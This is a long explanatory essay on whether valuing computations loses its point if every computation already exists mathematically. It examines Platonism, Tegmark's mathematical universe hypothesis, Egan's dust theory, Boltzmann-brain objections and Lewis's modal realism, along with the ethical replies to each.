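# Does computationalist value collapse if all computations already exist?

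## What is the argument that nothing is left to optimize?

Computationalism about value is the view that how good or bad an outcome is depends on the computations in it, not on the material that carries them out. On this view, a mind in a computer matters as much as the same mind in a brain. Several views in the philosophy of mathematics and speculative physics imply that every computation already exists, including every possible mind and every possible life. Someone who accepts computationalism and any of these views seems to have nothing left to do, because everything worth bringing about or preventing already exists.

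### Programs, outputs and running

A program is a finite list of instructions. A program together with an input is a computation, and its output is whatever the instructions return if someone follows them to the end. Fractran, a language devised by the mathematician John Conway, provides an unusually simple example. A Fractran program is an ordered list of fractions, and its input is a whole number. The program multiplies the number by the first fraction in the list that yields a whole number, repeats this with the result, and stops when no fraction yields one. For example, if the only fraction is 3/2 and the input is 36, which is 2² × 3², the number goes from 36 to 54 to 81 and the program stops. Each step replaces a factor of 2 with a factor of 3, so the result is 3⁴, and the program has added the exponents 2 and 2.

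Mathematics fixes the steps and the output of the multiplication whether or not anything carries them out. For example, the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is a definite digit, though no machine has ever calculated that many. To run a computation, a physical system such as a chip, a brain, or a person with a pencil has to go through the steps. A run takes time and energy, happens somewhere, and might not have happened.

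The argument applies to minds if a mind is a program. *Mathematical Consciousness*, an essay prompted by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, describes a simulated brain as a program that generates a series of very long numbers. If this is right, the steps of a whole life are facts of the same kind as the sequence 36, 54, 81, only longer.

The word "optimize" needs a definition too. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better; a loss function does the same with the sign reversed. An agent that is unsure what an act will lead to weighs the outcomes by their probabilities,

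EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

and picks an act a for which this sum is highest. Only differences between acts count: adding a thousand to every outcome changes no choice. If U has the same value c for every outcome that any act could lead to, then EU(a) = c for every act, and all acts tie. This is not a counsel of despair, or of doing nothing, since doing nothing is one of the tied acts. The agent simply gets no guidance from its utility function.

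### Why value might depend only on computations

The usual case for the view starts with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces one neuron in a patient's brain with a tiny device that receives and sends the same signals. The patient goes on talking, remembering and wincing as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until only devices remain. No single replacement could plausibly make the patient stop mattering. Each one preserves the pattern of signals, so the pattern seems to be what mattered all along.

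This rests on substrate independence, which Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, states (in order to reject it) as the claim that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of physical implementation. If thinking and feeling are what make a life go well or badly, then value does not depend on a particular kind of implementation either. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, adopt a view of this kind so that an agent's values can survive a change in its theory of physics. They locate value in "the computations realized by physical processes", and the restriction to physically realized computations is important.

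### The argument

1. The value of an outcome depends only on which computations exist.
2. Every computation exists, whatever the agent does.
3. So the value of the outcome is the same for every act.
4. So no act is better than any other.

Let E(a) be the set of computations that exist if the agent performs act a. Premise 1 amounts to V(a) = f(E(a)) for some function f. Under Premise 2, E(a) is the same set E* for every a, so V(a) = f(E*), a constant. Whether f adds up happiness, averages it, or gives priority to the worst off will change the constant, but V(a) will still be the same for every act. This is also true if f weighs some computations more heavily than others, as long as the weights do not vary with the act.

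Several views imply premise 2, the claim of plenitude. Platonism holds that mathematical objects exist independently of minds and matter, so it implies plenitude if computations are among those objects. Plenitude also follows from the physicist Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, which *Why Does Physics Exist* describes as making a mathematical abstraction concrete by holding that only the abstract exists. It also follows from dust theory, which a commenter on *Getting Over Dust Theory* summarizes as the view that the states of a world need not occur in sequence or in the same place.

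*Strong substrate independence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks for help with a train of thought that its author finds embarrassing and cannot stop. The post argues that if someone runs a Turing machine (an idealized computer) that encodes a universe with conscious beings in it, those beings are as real as we are. Turing machines are simple, so one of this kind could arise by chance, and its inhabitants would be real even if nobody outside recognized what the machine was doing. Even a Turing machine is more than the argument needs, because a program in the language Fractran uses only fractions and multiplication. These occur everywhere and don't depend on physical objects, since 2 + 2 = 4 with or without bottle caps to count. The post concludes that "every Turing-computable reality already exists to the extent that math itself does". Later in the thread, the author asks how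 to accept a "level 4" world, Tegmark's name for the totality of mathematical structures, and "still care about things getting created and destroyed within my visible universe".

In every step of that train of thought up to and including the chance machine, something carries out the computation, even if nobody notices, but in the last step the arithmetic has no location and nothing carries it out. The author has moved from "it does not matter which material does the work" to "it does not matter whether any material does the work", and the second does not follow from the first. One can pay a debt in coins, in notes or by bank transfer, but not with nothing. Neuron replacement does not support the second claim either, because there is a working brain of some sort in the skull at every stage of the operation.

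### GOOD and BAD

Suppose a computer is about to run BAD, a program that simulates a miserable life. If the agent presses a button, the computer will instead run GOOD, which simulates a happy life. The happy life has a value of +10, the miserable one has a value of −10, and the button has no other effect.

Suppose an agent's utility is the total value of everything that exists. Given plenitude, GOOD and BAD both exist, along with everything else. If everything else has total value K, the agent's utility is K + 10 − 10 = K whether or not it presses the button. There are infinitely many programs, so K may well have no finite value, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer either act.

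An agent that values only the computations that physical processes run gets a different answer. Let R be the value of everything else those processes are running. Pressing the button gives R + 10, and not pressing it gives R − 10. Pressing is therefore better by 20, even if GOOD and BAD both exist eternally as mathematical objects.

The agent might also care about what computations output. Suppose each simulation ends by printing 1 if the simulated person, looking back, is glad to have lived, and 0 if not. GOOD prints 1 and BAD prints 0 whether or not the agent presses the button, so an agent that cared only about these two outputs would have no reason to press it. But that is because neither program contains the agent or takes input from it. On the computationalist's view, the agent is also a computation, a program that receives a description of the button and returns "press" or "leave".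 Plenitude guarantees that this computation exists but doesn't determine which word it returns. If the agent cares about that word, or about the output of a larger program that includes it, such as a simulated town in which it lives, its decision may still matter to it. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to add the premise that no output the agent cares about depends on what it decides. Premise 2 leaves open the hard question of whether anyone can decide an output that mathematics fixes.

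So the argument is valid only for an agent that values the existence of computations. If we replace "exist" with "run" in premise 1, the conclusion no longer follows, because every computation could exist without every computation being run. Changing premise 2 to match would make the argument valid again, but premise 2 would then claim that physical processes run every computation whatever the agent does. That is a claim about the size and contents of the physical universe, and Platonism doesn't support it. Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from using "exist" in two senses. Neuron replacement makes premise 1 attractive when "exist" means "run", and Platonism makes premise 2 attractive when it means mathematical existence.

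Premise 1, in the sense of bare existence, has support if running a computation adds nothing. De Vassal argues that a simulation only lets an observer see how a system develops and does not create the system, so changing the simulation does not affect what it simulates. *The Cacophony Hypothesis* similarly claims in its subtitle that simulation "cannot call new consciousnesses into existence". On such a view, the button changes which life somebody could watch and does nothing for the person living it. But de Vassal concludes that substrate independence "proves too much" and that simulations of conscious beings are not necessarily conscious. This removes the support for premise 1, so the argument that value collapses lacks its first step.

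*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* approaches the question through programming practice. Hashlife is an algorithm for cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule) that skips over many time steps at once. According to the post, Hashlife differs only in degree from a single leap to the end of a simulated universe, and setting up the initial conditions may be enough to make a simulation real. This shows that it is hard to say how much work a computer must do before it counts as running something. But it gives the agent at the button no reason to be indifferent, because setting up the initial conditions of GOOD is itself a physical event that the agent can bring about or not.

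### Where one can resist

An objector can also distinguish existing from running and still have a second reply, which is to deny that computations are all that matters. Thagard gives one reason to deny it. Real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates, so Thagard thinks one material can be swapped for another much less freely than functionalists suppose. His objection damages the present argument most when there is no material at all, because a computation that nothing carries out uses no energy and would be a very poor candidate for a mind.

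*Questioning Computationalism* discusses a different objection from Sahil, a collaborator of the essay's author. Aliens scan a person who is lying in bed adjusting the blankets, then perfectly simulate the person and the room. The simulation will end if the alien computer overheats, but the simulated person keeps adjusting simulated blankets and thinking about simulated temperature. The person's mind is no longer connected to the upkeep of its own substrate. The essay accepts this as a technical flaw in some computationalist arguments but treats it as easy to fix by telling the simulated person about the computer. Sahil claims only that such connections are difficult to restore, not impossible. The objection looks weak as a case against computationalist value, because a person who is mistaken about what keeps them alive can still be happy or miserable.

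[Correction to the sentence just above, which contains a slip: it should read "As an objection to computationalist value it looks weak, since a person who is mistaken about what keeps them alive can still be happy or miserable."]

An agent can also value only computations but care about just some of them. A commenter on *Strong substrate independence* recommends that we stop worrying about existence and "start worrying about accessible vs inaccessible". An agent that follows this advice rejects premise 1, because whether the agent can access a computation is not a fact about which computations exist. Computations might also exist to a greater or lesser degree, or count for more or less, and acts might change the amounts. The post considers this idea, under the name of measure, and doubts that it would "add up to sanity".

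Another commenter in the thread disputes premise 2, holding that arithmetic is an abstraction that exists only in the systems that implement it, such as minds. If so, a computation that nothing runs does not exist in any sense, and the button determines which of the two lives exists.

The step from line 3 to line 4 assumes that only the value of an act's outcome can make the act better or worse. Someone who thinks that promising to press the button gives you a reason to press it, whatever the outcome is worth, can accept the first three lines and reject the fourth.

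Finally, the argument makes an agent indifferent only if it is certain of plenitude. Suppose the agent at the button counts what exists, gives plenitude a probability of 0.99, and thinks that otherwise only the computations that run exist. Then the expected utility of pressing the button is higher than that of leaving it alone by 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The possibility of plenitude shrinks the differences in expected utility between acts by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. This calculation assumes that K is finite and that utility is measured on the same scale under both hypotheses. If K is infinite, both expected utilities are infinite or undefined, and the agent needs some other way to compare its acts.

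## In what sense do all computations already exist?

How much probability plenitude deserves depends on what kind of existence is meant. A Platonist about numbers, a follower of Tegmark and a believer in dust theory can all agree that BAD, the program that simulates a miserable life, exists whether or not anyone presses the button, but they can disagree about whether anyone is miserable as a result.

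### Platonism

Platonism in the modern sense is the view that there are abstract objects. Balaguer (2024), in *Platonism in Metaphysics*, gives the standard definition of these as non-spatial, non-temporal, non-physical, non-mental and non-causal. The number 4, for example, has no location, never began, and has no effect on anything. Platonists also hold that abstract objects exist necessarily, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism and Theism* explains why this makes it doubtful that even God could have created them. If so, no human act could add or remove one.

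These objects include computations. Tegmark (2007) points out in *The Mathematical Universe* that a computer's memory is a string of bits, and so a whole number n. The computer's processing is a fixed rule f that turns one such number into another, and its whole history is the sequence n, f(n), f(f(n)) and so on. Anyone who believes in whole numbers and functions on them therefore already believes in every such sequence, which is all that plenitude requires.

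Mark Balaguer (1995), in *A Platonist Epistemology*, defends a much more generous view called full-blooded platonism, on which every mathematical object that could possibly exist does exist. He uses it to answer Paul Benacerraf's puzzle about how creatures in space and time could know anything about objects outside both. Hartry Field had compared mathematicians, as the platonist sees them, to someone who has reliable beliefs about daily life in a remote Nepalese village but no means of contact with it. Balaguer replies that if all possible Nepalese villages existed, such knowledge would be easy, because any consistent story you made up about a village would be true of one of them. He thinks all possible mathematical objects do exist, though not all possible villages. By "possible" he means logically possible, so every consistent, purely mathematical theory is true of some part of the mathematical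 realm.

The village example also shows that full-blooded platonism doesn't by itself imply that anyone has experiences. Suppose a mathematician describes a structure that matches a possible village in every detail, including the firing of each neuron in each villager. On Balaguer's view the structure exists. But he denies that all possible villages exist, so there may be no such village and no villagers. To conclude that someone still has the villagers' experiences, a Platonist must also assume that having the form of a mind is enough for experience, even when nothing in space and time has that form. The definition of an abstract object doesn't include this assumption, and is in tension with it because it calls abstract objects "non-mental".

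Balaguer's arguments also don't establish that the abstract objects exist. The 1995 paper defends Platonism against one objection without arguing that it is true. His survey *Realism and Anti-Realism in Mathematics* concludes that we have no good reason to prefer full-blooded platonism to fictionalism, which denies that mathematical objects exist. *Just what is Full-Blooded Platonism?* (2003) argues that each of Balaguer's formulations is either too strong, with consequences everyone rejects, or too weak to give a distinctive view. This last dispute matters little for plenitude, which needs only arithmetic. But if fictionalism is true, there are no unrun computations.

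### From an external reality to a mathematical one

Tegmark wants a stronger conclusion from a premise that most physicists would accept. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. There is an external physical reality completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of this reality must make sense to aliens or supercomputers that share none of our concepts, so its words can only be labels.
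3. A description of that kind picks out a mathematical structure, which is a set of abstract entities with relations between them.
4. If two structures have exactly matching relations, they are one and the same structure.
5. So the external reality is a mathematical structure.

Step 2 removes human meanings, which Tegmark calls "baggage". For example, the rules for adding even and odd numbers are "even and even make even", "even and odd make odd", "odd and even make odd" and "odd and odd make even". If we write 0 for "even", 1 for "odd" and + for "and", these rules become a small addition table in which 1 + 1 = 0. Both versions describe the same structure because they differ only in their labels.

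Step 4 is the weakest. Mathematicians rightly treat the order of eight books in a row and the order of eight people in a queue as the same order, but the books are not people. Someone could likewise think that the universe has a mathematical structure without being one. Tegmark answers that anything the universe had beyond its structure would have "no observable effects whatsoever". This is persuasive about an undetectable substance underlying the particles, but less persuasive about experience, because people who doubt that relations alone can amount to a pain regard pain as observable.

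So far the argument is only about our universe. To reach plenitude, Tegmark takes up the physicist John Wheeler's question of why our universe follows these equations and not others. If only some structures were physically real, there would be a fundamental division in reality with no explanation. He proposes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same, so every structure is as real as ours. He thinks this follows from his hypothesis, because if a physical world simply is a structure, ours can't have a further ingredient that the others lack.

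This gives the argument against optimizing a premise that Platonism could not, namely that people in these structures have experiences. According to Tegmark, any structure that contains a self-aware part will "perceive itself as existing in a physically real world". Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Vast Math* says more bluntly that self-aware creatures in all those places actually feel. If BAD is such a structure, the person in it is miserable even if no computer has run it.

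On this view, nothing we do can change which structures exist, because structures have no beginning or end. Tegmark pictures a world of moving particles, seen from outside time, as a tangle of spaghetti. A particle at constant velocity is a straight strand, two particles orbiting each other are strands wound into a double helix, and an observer is a thick bundle of strands. When the observer presses a button, that act is a bend in the bundle. Another structure, which also exists, contains a bundle without that bend.

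Critics have complained that this view allows anything to exist. Tegmark replies that people can imagine many things that are not mathematical structures. Without the connotations of its words, "God created Adam and Eve" describes only a set of three elements and a relation that the first bears to the other two, with nothing about omnipotence or creation. The physicist Don Page objected that not all structures can coexist, because spacetime might exist according to one and not according to another. Tegmark replies that structures don't make claims about what exists; some contain a spacetime and others don't.

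But if we also remove the meaning of "pain" from "BAD contains a person in pain", only entities and relations remain. Tegmark has to hold that sufficiently intricate relations amount to pain whatever we call them. A computationalist can deny this when nothing physical stands in those relations.

### Computable structures

Tegmark also worries that some structures are not well enough defined to exist. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To find out whether there is such a pair above a given number n, a program can search upwards from n and stop when it finds one. If there is a last pair, the program will search forever when n is large enough, but nobody knows whether there is a last pair. The work of Gödel, Church and Turing shows that for some questions of this kind, no program can stop with the correct answer in every case.

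He therefore proposes the computable universe hypothesis, according to which programs that are guaranteed to halt can compute all the relations that define our universe. If only structures defined by such relations exist, a finite string of bits can specify each one, so they can be put in a numbered list. The collection of all these structures is not itself on the list, because it has infinitely many defining relations, and this avoids paradoxes about a collection that contains itself.

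The restriction conflicts with virtually every successful theory in physics, because these theories use real numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, so it can't be fed into a program. Tegmark replies that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that the continuum may be an approximation to something discrete, just as the equations for fluids approximate the behaviour of atoms.

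The restriction still allows programs that never stop, so it does not weaken plenitude in this respect. For any program, there is a function that takes a number k and returns the program's state after k steps. This function always halts because it only has to run the program for k steps, even if the program itself would run forever. The whole history of every program is therefore a computable structure. Tegmark also mentions a stricter hypothesis that allows only finite structures. Even that hypothesis allows every finite stretch of every history, which is enough to include a human life.

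Numbering the items in a list does not determine how strongly to expect each one. It is impossible to draw a whole number at random with every number equally likely. If two numbers could be drawn this way, someone who saw the first should be certain that the second is larger, because almost all whole numbers are larger than any given one. Someone who saw the second number first would be equally certain that the first is larger. The usual remedy is to give the items unequal weights that add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

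Tegmark suggests weighting structures by the length of their descriptions. If a string of bits is read as the start of a binary fraction between 0 and 1, the string 101 covers the numbers from 0.625 up to 0.75, which is an eighth of the interval. A string of n bits covers 2⁻ⁿ of the interval, and this fraction serves as the weight, so simple structures, which have short descriptions, get large weights. Tegmark acknowledges the problem that the length of a description depends on the language. A structure with a description of 10 bits in one language and 110 in another gets 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight in the first, and no language is obviously the right one. Some writers also use such weights to guide choices, but here they are used to work out what observers should expect.

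### One computer for all programs

Tegmark reports a similar hypothesis from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that all halting programs, and certain others, correspond to physical realities. A single short program can run them all. It carries out the first step of program 1, then one more step of program 1 and the first of program 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. No program has to finish before the next one starts, so the short program reaches any given step of any program after a finite time, even if some programs never stop.

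This is much closer to what a computationalist cares about, because something carries out the steps. But it requires a machine that never stops and never fills its memory. Tegmark notes that our universe appears to lack the storage and time for unlimited computation. If so, the machine would have to be outside our universe, in some reality that is physical or nearly so. If such a machine exists, it runs both GOOD and BAD, and the agent with the button can't change the schedule because the agent is part of another program the machine runs. The mathematics of the schedule gives no reason to think that the machine exists.

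### Dust theory

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a simulated mind turns out not to need a machine to run it. Paul Durham experiments on a Copy of himself, a computer simulation of his brain and body. If he slows the simulation so that each simulated second takes a minute to compute, the Copy still counts to ten at what seems to it the normal speed, because its thoughts slow down equally. Durham then has the computer jump to the Copy's state ten seconds ahead and compute the states in between in reverse order. Computers in different places can also each compute a few of the states. Either way, it seems to the Copy that it counts from one to ten without a break.

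Durham reasons that if speed, order and place don't matter, perhaps no computer has to bring the states together. The universe is full of unconnected events, which he thinks of as dust. Under some ordering, these events already make up every state of the Copy and of everybody else. He is assuming that any sufficiently rich collection of physical events implements any computation, if it is read in a suitable way.

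*Dust*, a page by an unconvinced reader, objects to the reversed run on the grounds that nobody could calculate a final state complete with memories without first calculating the intermediate states that produce those memories. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, agrees that this is almost certainly true. He suggests that a computer could instead calculate the intermediate states in some obscure encoding and then produce them in the usual one, in any order. But this makes the experiment much weaker, because an ordinary run, from first state to last, has now taken place in the obscure encoding, and that run may have produced all the Copy's experiences.

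Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's initial state fixes its final state, including its memory of having counted to ten, so it would give the same report at the end regardless of what, if anything, happened in between.

A more basic objection is that a series of states can be conscious only if the earlier ones cause the later ones. Egan replies that the theory's main point is that causality is only correlation between states. Even if he is right, the dust does not obviously have these correlations. When a computer runs BAD, similar states regularly lead to similar successors, so an observer can predict what comes next. In the dust, we cannot use the events that stand for one state to work out where to find the next. We get a regular sequence only by choosing an ordering that produces one, so the regularity comes from our choice.

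Egan was asked why characters who believe in dust should pursue any goal, since the same total set of events will happen to versions of them whatever they do. He answered that some people would become passive and others would not, and that he chose the more interesting story. His answer is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't give the characters a reason to act.

### Why is the world so orderly?

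Egan does not take dust theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His own objection is empirical. If every arrangement of the dust that contains lasting observers were real, arrangements in which they lived amid chaos would outnumber the lawful ones by billions to one. But we find the same simple laws wherever we look. Smith (2000) had made much the same point on a mailing list, in *Re: Permutation City*.

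Egan already counts only arrangements that contain coherent minds, so we can't explain the order we find by saying that only a coherent mind could wonder about it. Such a mind needs order inside the head but does not need gravity to work in distant galaxies. A commenter on *Getting Over Dust Theory* suggests that lawful simulations may hold a higher density of observers. That would help if it were true, but dust can supply an observer without the long lawful history that normally produces one, so it is hard to see why lawfulness should make observers more common.

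Tegmark's hypothesis faces a version of the same problem. In a universe of random particles, chance will occasionally assemble a working brain with a full set of false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Tegmark considers the structure made up of all solutions to a classical field theory, with no restriction on initial conditions. Typical observers in it would be disembodied brains about to fall apart, so he concludes that we don't live there. But on his hypothesis that structure exists too, and its observers are as real as we are, so the hypothesis has to explain why we are not among them.

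A recent debate on this question began with Scott Alexander's essay *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released in audio in 2025. Alexander argues that existing "in possibility-space" is enough for a being to have experiences. He also argues that simpler mathematical objects "exist more", and that this explains why our physical laws fit on a chalkboard. The commenter Nevin Climenhaga replied that universes fit for life are so rare that Boltzmann brains in all the others would vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and he doubted that any principled way of weighting universes would change this.

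In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Alexander tried to estimate how the number of ordinary observers compares with the number of Boltzmann brains. He assumes one Boltzmann brain per 10⁵⁰⁰ years in a universe like ours, which is about 10¹⁰ years old, so there would be one brain per 10⁴⁹⁰ universes so far. If an inhabited universe has at least 10¹⁰ ordinary observers, it takes 10⁵⁰⁰ universes to produce as many Boltzmann brains as one inhabited universe has ordinary observers. A commonly cited estimate is that one universe in 10²²⁹ has the right constants for life, so ordinary observers would outnumber Boltzmann brains by a factor of 10²⁷¹.

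Alexander calls both inputs "extremely made up", and the calculation stops at the present age of the universe, although there may be unlimited time after the stars have gone out for brains to form by chance. He regards this as a paradox of infinity that already arises for a single universe. He may be right, but the paradox would then remain unsolved under the hypothesis too.

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued that the hypothesis destroys all reasoning from past to future. Infinitely many structures match our world up to this moment and then turn to jello, and infinitely many carry on as before. He thinks we can't dismiss the jello structures as rarer, because infinities of this sort are equal. Suppose there were infinitely many galaxies, each with ten billion people who are right about their world and one who is deceived. Moving people around could give every galaxy 100 trillion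 deceived people and still only ten billion who are right. Since this would neither create nor destroy anyone, there could not have been fewer deceived people to begin with.

Alexander replies that this way of counting gives absurd results about ordinary life. Among infinitely many worlds, infinitely many people are the richest in their world and infinitely many aren't. If that made the odds even, an ordinary person's chance of holding none of ten such records would be only about one in a thousand. Anyone who believes in infinitely many observers therefore has to weight them unequally, and Tegmark is no worse off than his critics.

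This shows that some weighting is necessary. If the weights on an infinite list of descriptions add up to 1, then all the descriptions beyond some length together count for almost nothing. But that length could be a billion pages, and up to that point the weights could favour jello. Alexander concedes that nobody has found a neutral language in which to measure simplicity. One could devise a scheme in which the single bit 1 stands for the entire world of Harry Potter, making it the simplest world. So the prediction of disorder does not refute the hypothesis, but the order we see supports it only if we also assume weights that nobody has justified.

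### Is the hypothesis empty?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the trouble with weights points to a worse problem, which is that the hypothesis is "devoid of content". He makes this criticism in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, which also praises Tegmark's later book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Aaronson agrees that the laws of physics hold without exception and are elegant mathematics. In that sense the world matches a mathematical structure, and he says believing so makes you "ready for freshman science class". But he can't see what we gain by adding that the world is the structure, or that all the other structures exist too.

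Aaronson's main complaint is that no finding would count against the hypothesis. Its supporters could take simple laws as showing that the universe is mathematical, and messy laws as showing that we are in a random structure among those that allow life. Tegmark predicts that science will continue to discover mathematical regularities, but Aaronson asks how we would recognize something that mathematics couldn't describe. In a 2007 paper, Tegmark says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute the hypothesis. But he explains in the same paper that if every outcome of a quantum experiment happens to some observer, almost all observers will see results that look perfectly random. It is difficult to imagine an experiment that could distinguish true randomness from this apparent randomness.

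A more promising test concerns the constants of nature. If we learned that the basic mathematics of our physics is unusual in allowing intelligent life, we might suspect that many other kinds of physics exist and that we live in one of the few that allow it. Overcoming Bias considers this Tegmark's strongest argument. Aaronson is unpersuaded, partly because the result may depend on what we count as an intelligent observer.

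A commenter on Alexander's essay objected that believing the hypothesis would have stopped physics at any earlier date. If someone in 1875 had asked how the Sun could have burned for billions of years, a believer would have answered that otherwise we wouldn't be here, and nobody would have looked for nuclear energy. Alexander replies that the hypothesis favours the simplest laws, so a believer has reason to look for one law behind many facts. The reply seems fair, but it depends entirely on the preference for simplicity, which scientists had anyway.

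Tegmark's hypothesis could be true even if it doesn't help physicists predict things like the mass of a particle. If it is true, BAD contains a miserable person. But Aaronson's criticism removes the evidence for the hypothesis, and without evidence there is little reason to give it a probability near 1.

Aaronson also takes the idea to an extreme. If pi is a normal number, every finite string of digits occurs in it infinitely often, including a complete record of your life in any code you like. He asks whether you are then more likely to be one of the copies in pi than the person reading this. This is dust theory with digits in place of events. The record of one day may be followed by the record of the next, but only by chance, and in most places something else follows it.

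### Is a description enough for experience?

Another of Alexander's commenters objected that mathematical objects are necessary only within a game whose rules we accept. The claim that they exist independently of our minds, the commenter said, is far more controversial. Alexander tries to avoid this objection by denying any difference between possibility and existence. He thinks a possible world needs nothing like the Secret Fire, which God uses in Tolkien's creation story to make a possible world real. We can confidently say that unicorns have one horn even though they don't exist. In the same way, he suggests, the plan of a possible world can include the fact that its inhabitants are conscious, and we inhabit one such plan.

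The comparison seems to count against him. "Unicorns have one horn" is true because unicorns have one horn in the stories, or because a unicorn would have one if it existed. That doesn't make any horn exist. If "the people in BAD are miserable" is true in the same way, then there is no misery, and an agent has no more reason to worry about it than about the horn.

*Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe* argues that we feel ourselves moving forward through time, and that mere mathematical objects would not. Tegmark had already proposed that an observer is a tube through spacetime, and perceives the series of perceptions along the tube as the passage of time. This explains how a timeless structure could contain an impression of time passing, provided that it contains impressions at all. Tegmark and the Platonist disagree about whether it does, and Tegmark settles the question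 by identifying mathematical existence with physical existence.

Premise 1 of the argument that nothing is left to optimize is plausible only for computations that a physical process runs, or that come with the experiences running them would produce. The last column of the table shows how this condition applies to each view.

| View | What exists | Does anyone in it feel anything? | Could an act change what exists? | Does it supply premise 2 in the sense premise 1 needs? |
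|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platonism about arithmetic | Numbers and functions, and so every computation, outside space and time | Only if the form of a mind is enough without anything that has it | No | No |
| Full-blooded platonism | Every logically possible mathematical object | Only on the same condition | No | No |
| Mathematical universe hypothesis | Every mathematical structure, each as real as our universe | Yes, wherever a structure has a self-aware part | No | Yes, if mathematical and physical existence are the same |
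| Computable universe hypothesis, applied to all structures | Every structure whose relations halting programs can compute | Yes, as above | No | Yes, on the same condition; no computation is lost |
| Schmidhuber's ensemble | Every program, run by one unlimited computer | Yes, if computationalism is true | No, because acts happen inside the programs | Yes, if there is such a computer |
| Dust theory | Scattered physical events, under every possible ordering | Yes, according to the theory | No, as long as enough events remain | Only if an arbitrary ordering of events counts as a run |

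## Does the existence of every possible world make ethics pointless?

Philosophers debated a version of this problem in the 1970s in response to modal realism, David Lewis's thesis that every possible world is as real as ours. Lewis also gave the best-known reply in defense of ethics, which a computationalist might hope to use.

### Modal realism

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, holds that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way. These worlds contain flesh-and-blood people and are not stories or abstract objects. Lewis accepts all the possible Nepalese villages that Balaguer denies. Each world is cut off from the others, so nothing in one is at any distance from anything in another or has any effect on it. Nobody lives in two worlds, but someone in another world may resemble you closely enough to be your counterpart. "You could have caught the train"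 means that a counterpart of yours catches it. The word "actual" works like "here", because each speaker uses it for their own world.

Lewis believes that possible worlds exist because they are useful. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains that they let philosophers define notions they would otherwise have to take as basic, much as sets let mathematicians interpret all their theories. Lewis doesn't treat this usefulness as decisive, because believing in the worlds may have hidden drawbacks, and a threat to ethics would be a major one.

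Modal realism also undermines the easiest reply to the argument that nothing is left to optimize. The reply is that an agent can value only the computations that physical processes run and ignore those that exist only as mathematics. But on Lewis's view, if computers could run the miserable life, BAD, and the happy life, GOOD, then computers in some worlds do run them. If the agent values everything that runs in any world, then once again the button makes no difference. The agent has a reason to press it only if it cares especially about its own world.

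### Adams and Smart

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, imagines God looking over infinitely many possible worlds, each complete in every detail, and asks what God gives to one of them by making it actual. On Lewis's theory, God gives it nothing, except that its inhabitants can truly call it "this world". Lewis argued that this explains why nobody can sensibly doubt being actual, just as nobody can sensibly doubt being here.

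Adams objects that we think of actuality as an absolute status. Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz seem to differ in more than their relations to us. Our values reflect this too, since we think it bad for evils to be actual, but not for them to occur in a merely possible world. Adams asks what is wrong with actualizing evils if they will occur in some other world anyway, and doubts that Lewis's theory can give an answer that is "completely satisfying ethically". He takes it for granted that actualizing evils is wrong, and counts the lack of a good explanation against the theory.

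Smart (1984), in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, asks why Smith should think that he ought not to kill Jones if all possible worlds are real. In one world Smith or a counterpart kills Jones or a counterpart, and in another the killing does not happen. By holding back, Smith ensures only that the killing is not in the world he calls actual, and his counterpart calls a different world actual. Smart concludes that "a truly universalistic ethics collapses", leaving an ethics of the speaker's own world, which he compares to one that considers only the good of one's own tribe or nation.

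The argument is that T, the total value of everything in all the worlds together, is the same whatever Smith does. T could not have been different, because the worlds already include every way things could go. This argument has the same structure as the one about computations, with worlds in place of programs.

Smart's solution is to stop believing in the other worlds and replace them with "complete novels", consistent sets of sentences that contain, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Someone deciding what to do can prefer that one novel be true rather than another, and nobody suffers in the false novels. This works well for people who wanted possible worlds only to help them reason about choices. People who accept Tegmark's hypothesis cannot replace the other structures with novels, because they have different reasons for thinking those structures are real.

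### Whose evils are they?

Lewis replies in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of his book. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, sets out the reply and criticizes part of it. Lewis's reply begins with ordinary desires, which he takes to be desires to have a certain property oneself. In Cresswell's example, someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody else will win if they don't, but this is no consolation, because they wanted to win themselves. A desire about all the worlds together would be futile, since the whole system could not have been different.

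Lewis similarly says that, morally, evils in other worlds are "neither here nor there", because they are not your evils. He admits that his view is a problem for especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximize total good regardless of where it is and who gets it. Everyone else can go on caring about what they do and what happens to the people around them.

Smart's comparison with a tribe, which makes this look like prejudice, is not quite fair, because a tribe can help or attack its neighbours, whereas nobody can do anything for the people of another world. Ignoring people is much easier to excuse when they are beyond help. That defence relies on lack of influence, but Lewis's remark that the evils are not yours sounds more like a claim about whom you are responsible for. Cresswell finds that a strange claim about morality. Some people similarly say of poverty abroad that we are responsible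 for our own, and others reject this.

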